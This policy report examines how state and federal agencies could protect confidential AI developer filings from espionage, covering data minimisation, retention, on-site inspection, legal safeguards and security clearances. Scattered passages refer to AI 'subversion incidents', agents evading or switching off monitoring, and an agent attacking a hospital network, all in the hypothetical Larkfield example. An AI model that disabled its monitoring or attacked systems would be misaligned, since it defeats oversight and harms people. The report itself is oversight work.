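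The actual filings overlap only partly. A thief who broke into a state office, for example, would not get the fuller European model reports. Merging the archives would therefore bring less benefit than if the filings were identical.

The weakest agency usually adds the most risk. Suppose three of the four agencies each have a 2% chance of a breach and the fourth has a 12% chance. The chance of at least one breach is about 17%. Making the first three perfectly secure would reduce it only to 12%, but cutting the fourth agency's risk to 2% would reduce it to less than 8%. An agency that spends heavily on security therefore has good reason to ask how the others store their copies, and a developer has good reason to send the weakest agency no more than the law requires.

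Sharing reports between agencies creates more copies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), which considers exchanges among national AI safety institutes, says that the chance of a leak rises with the number of recipients. It also warns that companies not legally required to provide information may withhold it from an institute that shares too widely. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. A notice alone might reveal little, but attaching the report would put copies in offices the department does not control.

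Other collections are starting to appear alongside the filings. An executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse that would help find software vulnerabilities, confirm them and coordinate repairs. FedScoop reports that industry's cooperation is voluntary. A list of unrepaired flaws could be more immediately useful to an attacker than a risk summary, and hackers gained access to Treasury workstations in 2024.

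Some proposals would reduce the number of archives. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would adopt the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on testing AI models. If one federal office received the filings instead of three state offices, spies would have fewer archives to target. The state offices would still have to destroy their old files, because otherwise the federal archive would add to the number of copies.

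A federal law would not necessarily end state reporting. The FRONTIER bill, as described in the post *Congress moves at tech pace*, would require federal incident reports from any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. But it would override state law in only three areas and would let states continue to regulate how companies deploy AI. Companies might have to file with both levels of government, depending on how the final text divided authority between them.

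Kolt and colleagues suggest a different way to use several agencies, in which each receives only the information it is best placed to handle. A cybersecurity agency might get the reports on hacking, and a biosecurity agency those on biological weapons. If four agencies each held a different part and had a 5% chance of a breach, the chance that a thief got something would still be 18.5%, but the chance of getting all four parts would be about 0.0006%.

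If the reports were divided among agencies by subject, someone who stole the cybersecurity agency's reports could still compare every company's cybersecurity weaknesses. Assigning each company to a different agency would prevent that, but it would also prevent the agencies from comparing companies, so none would know whether its own company was unusually dangerous.

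## Deciding what the agency should hold, and for how long

An intruder can't steal what the agency never received or has already destroyed. Data minimisation, collecting and keeping no more information than the agency's task requires, therefore still helps after every other defence has failed. But holding less information also limits what officials can check.

Before adding a field to the reporting form, an official should write down the decision it would inform. This should concern a specific action, such as whether to question the company before a large training run starts, rather than a general aim like staying aware of developments. The official can then work down the choices below and stop at the first one that gives enough information to make that decision. The examples come from Larkfield, the fictional developer in the specimen quarterly report.

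| Choice | Example | What a thief gets | What the agency can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the item | Names of the people who can approve a copy of the weights | Nothing | Whether the right people have that power |
| Take a range or a yes/no answer | AI systems make 40–50% of research contributions | The company's rough position | Small changes, and how the company counted |
| Take a summary | Three subversion incidents, one of them serious | The company's own outline | What the company left out |
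| Take an industry-wide total | Average capital share of all developers | The general trend | Which company is moving fastest |
| Inspect in place and keep a finding | "Weight storage inspected on 4 March; follow-up due" | The finding | The evidence, unless an inspector goes back |
| Take the full document | The complete account of an incident | Everything in it | Only what the document omits |

### What ranges, summaries and totals hide

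The width of a range determines which changes officials can see. The share of research contributions made by Larkfield's AI systems rose from 33% to 41%. If the form used 25-point ranges, both figures would fall between 25% and 50%, and officials would see no change. Ten-point ranges would show a rise, but a move from 39% to 41% would look the same as one from 31% to 49%.

A yes/no answer reveals even less. It works best when the agency has already decided to act at a threshold, for example by visiting any company whose AI systems do at least half of its research. But a company just above the threshold has a reason to change how it counts so that it falls below, and officials would find that hard to notice without the underlying figure.

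Summaries of subversion incidents leave out the details that help explain them. In their March paper on metrics, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies record what an AI system attempted in each incident, on which task, how staff detected it and why it probably happened. The summary version gives only the number and severity of the incidents. An official who saw the number double would not know whether the systems had behaved worse or the company had become better at catching them.

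Someone has to add up the companies' figures to produce an industry-wide total. If each company sends its own figure to the agency, the agency ends up holding the individual figures it wanted to avoid. An outside auditor could add them up instead, or the companies could disguise their figures. Suppose Larkfield spends $6 billion on computing and a rival spends $4 billion. They privately agree on a random number, say 17. Larkfield adds it and reports 23, the rival subtracts it and reports −13, and the agency still gets the correct total of 10. If every pair of companies in a larger group does the same with its own, much larger random number, the agency learns little beyond the total. A total over so few firms may still reveal one firm's figure, and the agency could not detect a false figure included in it.

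### How the SEC shrank its trading database

The SEC has cut down a large repository, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), after a long dispute about its security. The CAT is a database of orders and trades in American shares and options. It grew out of the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by around 9% within minutes, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). Regulators' records were in separate systems then, so it was impractical to follow an order from one market to another. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build a single database, and in 2016 it approved their plan. Brokers were to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number, which the database would store apart from the trades.

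Several groups and officials objected. SIFMA (2025), a trade association for securities firms, said it had raised concerns for a decade. Another association warned in 2020 that a criminal who knew someone's name, address and recent trades could impersonate that person or their broker. Four senators wrote to the SEC in 2022, and in a later letter Scott and Cotton (2025) complained of "unwarranted collection" of data from millions of investors. The head of FINRA, the private body whose subsidiary runs the database, also wanted the collection of personal data to stop.

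The SEC gave way in stages:

| Date | What the SEC did | What stayed in the database |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Stopped requiring Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers | Names, addresses and years of birth |
| February 2025 | Stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for people with a US Social Security or taxpayer number | Data on foreign customers and organisations, and everything already stored |
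| January 2026 | Extended the change to all customers and approved the deletion of stored personal data | A code for each customer, linked to trades |
| March 2026 | Allowed the operators to delete all data older than three years | About three years of trades |

The SEC removed the data as a precaution. Its *Order Granting Exemptive Relief* (2025) cites the growing sophistication of criminals but no theft from the CAT itself. The order acknowledges that investigators, who could previously look up a customer's code and see a name, now have to ask a broker, which takes time and manual work. An inquiry that starts with a named person is harder still, because the investigator may have to ask every broker whether that person has an account. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw dissented, according to Global Relay's *SEC announces exemption for CAT personal information requirement*.

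But the SEC kept the feature it cared about most, a single code for each customer across all brokers. With it, regulators can see that the same person placed a suspicious series of trades before they find out who that person is. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) explains that the database would be much less useful without this link. An AI agency could similarly identify the information it most needs to keep from its own filings, such as the few figures that show whether automation is speeding up.

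The database still held personal data after collection ended. FINRA chief Cook points out in *Eliminating All PII from CAT* that record-keeping rules obliged the CAT to keep what brokers had reported since 2022. The SEC had to grant an exemption from those rules before the operators could delete the data, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*.

The customer codes also protect people less than they seem to. Brokers scramble each Social Security number before sending it, and the system turns the result into a code. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, argued that an attacker could reverse the scrambling. There are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a computer could scramble them all and look for a match. The exchanges replied that they keep the scrambled numbers in an isolated system, and that without them the database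 couldn't recognise a returning customer. Codes would protect AI developers even less, because a thief who stole a report labelled "Developer C" would have perhaps 15 names to try and could probably guess the right one from the contents.

The same group pointed out that an older system, which regulators use to request trading records, still contains Social Security numbers in plain text. An AI agency could make a similar mistake if it trimmed its main archive while another office kept the full reports.

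A broker is usually not the suspect when the SEC asks it for a customer's name, but if an AI agency leaves the details with Larkfield and later asks for them, the agency alerts the company to the investigation. The agency therefore needs a rule that developers must preserve what they did not send. The SEC has proposed something comparable. Its November 2026 plan to take direct control of the CAT would require brokers and exchanges to keep records of what they report for at least three years, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. The plan still excludes personal data (SEC (2026)).

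### Reading records on the developer's premises

Inspection in place means officials or auditors read records on the developer's premises or systems and the agency keeps no copy. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues point to two American models: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who can watch work at a power plant and question staff, and the OCC's bank examiners.

At Larkfield, an inspector could read the access rules for the model weights on a company computer, ask an engineer to try making a copy the rules forbid, and check whether the alarm went off. The agency would keep only a sentence or two saying what the inspector tested and whether Larkfield had to fix anything. Someone who stole that record would not learn how the storage is laid out.

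After the OCC was breached, some banks stopped sending it documents electronically, but its examiners could keep supervising them by working inside the banks. If an inspector emails detailed notes to the office, however, an intruder like the one at the OCC can again read the information.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside it. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Neither California's law nor New York's requires the companies to keep these voluntary pledges, and an evaluator who works for such a company by invitation may have no duty to tell the state anything. Before an agency drops a field because an evaluator will cover it, officials should find out whether the evaluator has started work, which records they can open, and whether they can report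 a problem without the company's consent.

Critics of inspection in place worry about capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the company does. An inspector who spends years among the same engineers may start to trust their explanations or hope for a job at the company. Rotating inspectors between companies would help, as would a waiting period before they could work for one. An evaluator paid by the company is in a weaker position than a government inspector, because the company can decline to renew the contract.

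Staffing is a harder constraint. Two resident inspectors at each of 15 companies would make 30 people, a lot for an office as new as New York's. Periodic visits would take less staff time, but officials would miss much of what happened between visits. If two officials spent one day at each company every quarter, the visits would take 2 × 15 × 4 = 120 working days a year, roughly half of one person's time before travel and preparation.

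A company could also alter its records after the inspector left. To guard against this, the inspector can calculate a cryptographic hash of each important document. The hash is a short string that changes if anyone edits even one character. The agency keeps the hash, while the document stays with the company. If a dispute arises three years later, officials can check whether the company's copy still produces the same hash.

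This method needs the same care as the CAT's scrambled numbers. If a file contained only a percentage, such as 41%, a thief could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this, as long as the company keeps that number in the file. A hash also can't show that a document was honest. To check that, the inspector has to compare the document with raw logs or arrive without warning.

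The objection that inspection leaves no record for later comparison is stronger. Suppose an accident in 2028 reveals a warning sign that nobody had thought to look for. An agency with two years of full reports could search them that afternoon, while one with only short findings would have to ask each company. Asking standard questions on every visit would preserve the trends that officials expected to need, and requiring developers to keep the original reports would cover much of the rest. But the search would still be slower, and it would depend on companies having followed the rule.

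### How long to keep each filing

If five developers each file a report every quarter, the agency receives 20 reports a year. It will have 40 on file if it keeps each report for two years, but only 10 if it keeps each for six months. Someone who broke in for a single day would therefore get a quarter as many reports under the six-month limit.

Short retention helps less against an intruder who stays a long time. The OCC's intruder read email for about 21 months. If the agency were breached for that long, it would lose all 35 new reports from seven quarterly rounds, plus those already on file, for a total of 75 with two-year retention or 45 with six-month retention.

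Officials need more than six months of data to see a trend, but they don't need to keep the full reports. Before deleting a report, they could copy three figures from it, as ranges, into a separate table. Eight quarters of figures from five developers would make 120 entries, which fit on a page or two. A thief could learn each company's general direction from this table, but not its techniques or security arrangements.

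Some documents should have their own retention period. An agency could delete a routine summary once the next one has arrived and an official has compared the two. It may need to keep an incident report until the company has fixed the problem and any investigation is over, and could then replace the report with a short finding.

Public-records law may forbid some of these deletions. A government office generally can't destroy official records at will, and a pending records request or lawsuit can require it to keep a document past its scheduled deletion date. The agency should get legal approval for its retention periods before the first filings arrive. New York can still do this for the summaries due in 2027.

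Storage costs are unlikely to push the agency to delete old AI summaries. Markets Media's *SEC Cuts Cost of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported that the SEC allowed CAT data older than three years to be deleted as part of a package to reduce costs, because storing so many trades is expensive. But sixty AI summaries a year cost almost nothing to store. Automatic deletion is safer than relying on somebody to remember, and it has to cover backups, mailboxes and copies that the agency sent to other offices.

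### The specimen report after reduction

Here is what the agency might hold if it applied these choices to Larkfield's quarterly report.

| Field | Choice | What the agency holds | What it can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems' share of research contributions | Range | 40–50%, up from 30–40% | The exact rise |
| Capital share | Industry-wide total | The average for all developers | Whether Larkfield is shifting money from staff to computing faster than its rivals |
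| Computing power | Range | AI systems doing research used 10–20% | How Larkfield divides the rest |
| Efficiency | Drop the method | Half the computing power of a year ago for the same score | Where the gain came from |
| High-stakes decisions | Yes/no answers | An AI system proposed the size of a training run: yes. A large run will start within six months: yes | The start date |
| Subversion incidents | Summary and inspection | Three, one serious; an inspector has read the full account | What the agents did and how long monitoring failed |
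| AI permissions | Inspection in place | Inspected; follow-up due | Which actions need no human review |
| Protection of weights | Inspection in place | Inspected; follow-up due | The sites, the names and the missing exit checks |

Six of the eight original entries had a high grade on at least one of the espionage tests. None of the reduced entries clearly deserves a high grade, although a thief would still learn that a large training run was coming. Officials who wanted to discuss the run beforehand could ask Larkfield for the date at a meeting and leave it out of the file.

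The computing entry also became more relevant to AI research automation. Chan and colleagues suggest looking at how much computing power the company uses to run AI systems internally, especially compared with how much it uses to serve customers. The reduced entry gives the internal figure, but not the full breakdown of research spending that the September paper calls for to estimate whether progress could run away. An evaluator inside Larkfield could make that estimate and send the agency only the result.

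Even a short finding can help a spy. If Larkfield's file were the only one that said "follow-up due", a thief would know which company had a weakness. The agency could avoid this by scheduling a follow-up visit with every developer and using the same words in every file.

Three of the eight entries depend on an inspector. An agency without one should not accept "inspected" from the company's own staff. It would have to take a fuller summary or admit that it can't check those subjects yet.

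### Signs that the files are growing back

Free-text attachments are an early sign that the agency is receiving more than it needs. Larkfield's lawyers might fill in every range correctly and then attach a 30-page explanation, perhaps so that nobody could later accuse the company of hiding something. The portal should accept only the fields on the form and limit the length of any written answer. If a developer sends extra material anyway, an official should quickly decide whether the agency needs it and, if not, delete it if the law allows.

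Drafts in email are harder to see. A developer may ask an official whether a draft is acceptable, and the official may reply with questions about passages the developer planned to cut. The mailbox then contains a fuller report than the repository does. A monthly search for emails from developers with attachments would show how often this happens.

Fields that nobody has used are a sign that the agency asked for too much. Once a year, officials should list the decisions that each field informed over the past four quarters. They should drop any field that informed none, unless its purpose is to warn of rare events such as subversion incidents.

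## Legal protection and handling rules

A confidentiality clause bars officials from releasing a filing but does not protect it from theft. The law must also require the agency to secure the filing. Many laws only forbid release, though a developer who sees the word "confidential" could easily assume that they also require security.

An exemption from a public-records law gives even less protection. It generally lets an agency refuse a journalist's request, but does not prohibit the agency from releasing the document voluntarily.

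### The state laws

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries, employees' reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | The same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' papers |
| Duty to protect internal-use reports | "All necessary precautions" | "All reasonable precautions" | "All necessary precautions" |
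| Who may read them | Staff with "a specific need to know" | "Personnel authorized to know" | Staff with "a specific need to know" |
| What the state may pass on | Incident reports, employees' reports | Incident reports, internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| To whom | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | The same as California |
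| Whether officials must weigh the risks first | Yes, "strongly" | No, but they may | Yes, "strongly" |

Need to know is the rule that a person sees a document only if a specific duty requires it, whatever their rank or clearance. In SB 53, the California Legislature applied it to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". It is unclear whether that includes incident reports. The sentence comes straight after the one on quarterly summaries, which suggests that legislators had only those in mind. But every incident report must state whether internal use was involved, and a report of an incident that did involve it is plainly related to internal use. SB 53 seems to impose no duty to safeguard a report about a released model or a warning from an employee, although either could be the most damaging document the state holds. The Office of Emergency Services would do better to apply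 need to know to all of these documents.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is looser about access. It allows a manager to authorise the whole office to read the summaries, including people who don't work on them.

New York's exemption also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421 of the act, but developers file their summaries under section 1422. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature meant it, and the state's ordinary trade secret exemption could also cover much of the content. Still, someone demanding the summaries could argue that the clause doesn't cover them, and the legislature could prevent this by correcting the section number. The clause also doesn't mention the disclosure statements, which name three contacts at each large developer. A spy might target these people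 with deceptive emails.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General to protect internal-use reports. Developers must send incident reports to both offices, so each incident report is in two archives from the start.

Illinois also has the best provision in the three laws for keeping secrets out of government. From 2028, an independent auditor with access to unredacted documents must check every large developer each year. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents. The state receives a redacted report, and the developer keeps the full one. A developer could abuse these rules by restricting notes so tightly that the auditor had trouble supporting a critical finding.

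The penalties in the California and New York laws apply to developers. A large developer that fails to file faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for a repeated violation in New York. Neither law's penalty section covers an official who leaks a filing or an office that loses one, though other state laws may.

The phrase "all necessary precautions" names no standard that an auditor could check. OPM had a similar duty under the Privacy Act of 1974, which required federal agencies to protect personal records with appropriate safeguards, yet it went on using password-only logins for years. Before the filings arrive, a state office should therefore write down which security standard it has adopted, so that someone can test whether it complies.

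### The European and federal clauses

Europe's AI Act has the most complete clause. Article 78 requires authorities to request only "strictly necessary" data, adopt "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures", and delete the data once they no longer need it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The reporting sections of the three state laws do not require deletion.

The European Commission's security rules also apply to filings at the AI Office. A 2015 Commission decision requires staff to protect sensitive unclassified information, including anything covered by professional secrecy, and officials remain bound by this duty after they leave. A companion decision sets four levels of EU classified information. Staff need a security clearance for the upper three levels, but only a briefing and a need to know for the lowest. The AI Office could therefore classify a description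 of a developer's defences at the lowest level and still share it with some staff who lack a clearance.

According to the Federal Register, the US Commerce Department's 2024 plan would have had the Bureau of Industry and Security treat all answers as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. That section, as published on govinfo, provides that such information "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the President finds that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

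Section 705(d) is stronger than a records exemption because it forbids release, but it does not require officials to safeguard the information. An official who carelessly left every company's answers on an open server would not have wilfully disclosed them, so would probably not have committed an offence under the section.

Section 705 once had stricter wording for the unpublished files of the Office of Price Stabilization, which collected information from businesses to control prices during the Korean War. The section's legislative notes show that nobody could disclose those files to the public "or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. Congress struck out that paragraph in 1992. The surviving clause doesn't mention other agencies, so it is arguable whether an official who gives a copy to another department has "disclosed" it. A new reporting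 law could reuse the old wording to settle the question.

### Six federal categories compared

The federal government has stricter rules for some information that companies give it. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law or policy requires agencies to safeguard. It includes special categories for critical infrastructure, chemical plants and nuclear sites, each with its own rules.

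| Category | Could it cover a compulsory AI filing? | Who may see it | Storage and sending | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret protection | Yes, at a federal agency | Officials authorised by law | No specific rules | Fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal |
| CUI | Yes, at a federal agency | Anyone with a "lawful government purpose" | Behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked drawer; may go by ordinary post | Discipline, plus any penalty in the underlying law |
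| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | No, only voluntary submissions | Trained users with a need to know, including state officials | In a secure environment; sent only by approved means | Fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal, for federal officials |
| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | No, only chemical plants | Trained users with a need to know | In a safe or similar container when unattended | Civil penalty and discipline |
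| Safeguards Information | No, only nuclear sites and materials | People with a need to know who pass a background check | In a locked security container; two sealed envelopes for the post | Civil penalty, or up to two years in prison for a wilful breach |
| Classified information | Sometimes, at a federal agency | People with a clearance and a need to know who have signed a secrecy agreement | In approved safes and on approved networks | Up to 10 years in prison under the Espionage Act, and more for passing secrets to a foreign government |

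A state office can copy any of these handling rules, but it can't give its files the federal penalties that go with them.

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information status covers only what companies volunteer, because Congress created it to persuade them to tell the government about their weaknesses. A description of data-centre security that a developer offered CISA without being asked might qualify, but the same description in a compulsory filing would not. The chemical category is of little use, even temporarily, because Congress let the programme behind it lapse in July 2023.

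The rules for Safeguards Information are the best model for an AI law. They cover the security plans that private companies write for nuclear plants, and they bind both the companies and their regulator. An engineer can read a plan without a security clearance, after an FBI fingerprint check and a background check. The rules are specific enough to follow without a lawyer. For example, staff must work on the plans on computers that unauthorised people can't reach through a network. Congress would have to pass a law to create an AI equivalent.

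In the meantime, a federal office that received AI filings would have to treat them at least as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Access to CUI requires only a "lawful government purpose", which is much easier to show than a need to know and which an official in another department could often claim. The office could narrow access by adding a marking that CUI allows, such as one that limits the filings to federal employees or bars foreign nationals.

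Penalties are probably the least useful protection against spies. Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government already carries up to 15 years in prison under American law, but an intelligence officer working from abroad has little reason to fear arrest. Penalties may deter an employee tempted to sell a filing, but a locked container helps against both the employee and the officer.

### When the government can classify a company's data

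Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets four conditions for classifying something new:

1. An official with the legal power to classify makes the decision.
2. The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information falls within a listed subject.
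4. The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Parts of an AI filing could fit a listed subject, such as scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, or the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. Larkfield's entry on who can approve a copy of its weights might well meet the fourth condition too, if a stolen model could help someone attack the United States.

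The condition on ownership and control is harder to meet, because Larkfield wrote the entry about its own business. Once Larkfield files the entry, a federal agency controls access to the filed copy, and an official could reasonably argue that this is enough. That argument doesn't cover the original on Larkfield's computers. Unless a contract or another law gave the government control over the original, Larkfield's staff could still discuss its contents openly, even if the agency's copy was classified. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produces it, but no comparable law covers AI.

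The agency's own analysis is easier to classify, since the government produced it. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something damaging that the separate items don't. A table ranking five developers by the weakness of their defences could meet that test even if no single filing did. Classifying only the table would protect what a thief wants most from a shared archive, and the developers could still discuss their own reports with the agency.

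Classifying the filings themselves would severely restrict who could work with them. California's officials could not read the federal version without clearances, even if they already held a similar report from the same company. Outside auditors would also need clearances. Larkfield's foreign researchers generally could not get them, so the engineer who best understood an incident might not be allowed to read the agency's questions about it. An agency could justify these restrictions for a few paragraphs, but hardly for a whole quarterly report.

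A state office can't classify anything under the order. If Larkfield sent the same paragraph to Sacramento and Washington, a federal classification would not protect the copy in Sacramento.

### Handling a filing inside the agency

Whatever the legal category, the agency has to give its staff rules that they can follow from the moment a filing arrives.

Larkfield should mark each paragraph of its report, not just the cover, so that officials can separate the harmless parts. Each mark should name the group that may read the paragraph and the date when the restriction ends. Developers will tend to choose the highest level for everything, since doing so has no downside for them, so an official should check the marks when the report arrives. File names should be numbers, because a name like "Larkfield weight storage" would show an intruder who got only a list of files where to look.

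The agency should log who opens each document, when, and for what task. Someone other than the system administrator should read the log, because administrators can open everything. If five officials read 20 reports a quarter, a supervisor could check every entry in a few minutes a week.

Officials should make no copies by default. Notes, excerpts and screenshots count as copies, and should carry the mark of the most sensitive paragraph they draw on. Otherwise the agency could lock away Larkfield's entry on missing exit checks while an official's summary of it sat in a mailbox. Staff also need a rule about AI assistants, because an official who pasted Larkfield's report into an outside chatbot for a summary would send a copy to the chatbot's supplier, which might be one of Larkfield's competitors.

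If staff must print, the agency should give them one printer in the reading room, number every printout, and require a signature for each copy. Many office printers store the documents they print, so a technician has to wipe or destroy the memory before the machine leaves the building.

Officials should never travel with the filings, because border officers in many countries can search a laptop and hotel rooms are easy to enter. An official visiting Larkfield can take a list of questions, without the details that prompted them, and read the company's own copy of the filing there.

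### Sharing with other agencies, legislatures and allies

Sending copies of a report to less secure offices can defeat the protections on the original. Suppose an agency keeps Larkfield's incident report on an offline computer, with a 1% chance of theft in a year. It then sends copies to five other offices, where each copy has an independent 5% chance of theft over the same year. The chance that someone steals at least one copy is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95⁵, or about 23%, and almost all of that risk comes from the other offices.

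The state laws do little to protect reports after they are passed to other government bodies. California and Illinois officials must think carefully before passing on a report, but the transfer provisions don't set storage rules for the recipient. The New York State Senate extended the records exemption to every copy that the state's AI office sends to another government body. That works within New York, but the state can't change Texas or federal records law. The act also doesn't define "governmental entities", which would matter if states adopted Narayan's proposal to exchange reports across the country.

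If New York accepts a federal reporting rule in place of its own, a developer that uses the federal rule must send the state a copy of each incident report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities.

A written agreement before any transfer can close some of these gaps. It has legal value in California, where the general records law lets an agency share an exempt document with another agency without losing the exemption if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential and authorises in writing anyone who reads it. The agreement should also require the recipient to follow the same handling rules, forbid forwarding without consent, and set a date for returning or destroying the copy.

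Often the other office doesn't need a copy. A lawyer from the Attorney General's office, for example, can read the report where it is kept. For urgent warnings, the agency could borrow the "tear line" from intelligence services, which write a short version of a secret report that more people may see. If one of Larkfield's agents had attacked a hospital network, other hospitals would need to know how to recognize and block the attack, but not the name of the model or how Larkfield's monitoring failed.

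Legislatures are harder to bind to confidentiality, partly because their members have a legitimate claim to oversee the agency. The US Constitution also protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for it. An agency therefore can't rely on a confidentiality agreement with members who have this protection. It can instead brief them, or let them read a numbered copy in its own reading room with their phones left outside. It can answer most questions about its work from its findings rather than from the reports themselves.

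Sharing reports with allies carries another risk, since many have AI industries of their own. Article 78 also allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the Union that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. These arrangements should let the sender decide whether the recipient may share the information further. Even then, an ally's systems could be breached, or its officials could be tempted to help a domestic company. A finding that a certain kind of agent tends to switch off its monitoring would help an ally's regulator about as much as the filing behind it, and would be much safer to send.

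When a filing is due for destruction, the log should show where each copy went, and the agency should get written confirmation from each recipient that it has destroyed its copy. Paper copies need a shredder that cuts finely enough; under the nuclear rules, strips may be up to a quarter of an inch wide if staff mix the pieces of several pages together.

### The public's claim to know

SB 53 includes the California Legislature's reasons for both openness and secrecy. In the opening findings, the Legislature declared that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust", and that mandatory reporting should inform the public as well as the government. The state constitution requires the closing findings because the law limits access to official records. In them, the Legislature declared that the filings may contain information that could threaten public safety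 or compromise the response to an incident, but it did not mention espionage.

The public has a strong claim to see these reports, because the people a catastrophe might hurt never agreed to the risk. Outside researchers could also find mistakes that a small office missed. Secrecy protects officials as well as companies, because people cannot ask why an agency ignored a warning they never knew about.

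Publication, however, would give foreign intelligence services everything in the reports without any need for spying, and developers would probably write even thinner summaries if they knew journalists would read them. These are good reasons to withhold the location of a company's weights, but poor reasons to withhold a general statement that it found no serious risk. The state laws exempt whole documents from disclosure, so the exemption covers both kinds of information.

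The state exemptions also have no end date. Executive Order 13526 requires officials to set a date or event for declassification, normally within 10 years and within 25 in all but exceptional cases. It also forbids them to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. A routine quarterly summary in California could stay closed for longer than many military secrets. A legislature could fix this by giving each field an expiry date based on how quickly the information becomes outdated, and by adopting the federal ban on using secrecy to prevent embarrassment.

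For now, the public will mostly have to rely on annual reports that anonymise and combine information about incidents. California must start producing these reports in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. If only one developer has a serious incident in a year, the combined figures will describe that incident, and press coverage may already have named the company. Officials may have little left to publish if they omit enough detail to protect the company.

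New York could require developers to publish more without a new statute. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the act allows the Department of Financial Services to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The department could use this power to require developers to publish the harmless fields themselves, such as the share of research that AI systems perform. The public could then compare the companies without waiting for an annual report.

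## Clearances and access for the people who read the reports

Many people could end up with access to a quarterly report from Larkfield. An analyst reads it, a lawyer checks whether it satisfies the law, and a technical expert, perhaps on loan from a university, judges whether its claims make sense. System administrators and contractors have no reason to read it, but they can often open every file on the machines they maintain. Legislators' staff may also ask for a copy.

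In New York, the people who read the reports already work in several offices. WRFA reported that the governor brought the state's central IT office and its homeland security division into the preparations for the RAISE Act. The Attorney General's new AI unit will lead enforcement of the act and provide technical help on other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A lawyer on an unrelated fraud case may therefore work with someone who has read the filings.

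New York has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, which will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. More than 80 scientists will contribute. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, which Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* calls a potential hole in the programme. That limit helps protect against spies, because opening the confidential filings to the centre could add more than 80 readers.

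In California, the Office of Emergency Services leads the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose website links to the reporting portal. According to the statute on FindLaw, the centre's members include the FBI, the Secret Service, two state university systems and an association of utilities. If the Office of Emergency Services assigned the centre to read the filings, it would have to bar most of those members from seeing them.

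### Whether readers need a clearance

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. The state filings are unclassified, so officials in California and New York don't legally need a clearance to read them. A federal agency's staff would need one only for material that the agency had classified, such as a table ranking the developers by how weak their defences are.

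| Clearance | What it opens | What the check involves | Average time, January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Information whose release could seriously damage national security | Mostly records, such as arrests, debts and past jobs | 85 days |
| Top Secret | Information whose release could do "exceptionally grave damage" | Records, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know them | 148 days |
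| Energy Department Q | Nuclear weapons information up to Top Secret | The same investigation as for Top Secret | Reported separately by the department |
| EU clearance | The upper three levels of EU classified information | The official's home country does the vetting, then the EU institution authorises access | Depends on the country |

A Q clearance matters here mainly because scientists at the national nuclear laboratories often hold one. A federal agency could borrow such a scientist without waiting for a background investigation from scratch.

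The times come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council oversees federal vetting, and its targets are 40 and 75 days. The process is considerably faster than a year earlier, when the averages were 122 and 206 days. But these figures leave out the slowest tenth of cases, and the backlog of investigations had started to grow again by the summer.

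Contractors seem to wait longer. ClearanceJobs reports an average of 243 days for their Top Secret clearances across all cases. The investigation took 97 of those days and the decision took 126. All of these numbers are rough. Congress's auditor, GAO, cites a 2023 review which found that several of seven intelligence organisations had not recorded their processing times accurately.

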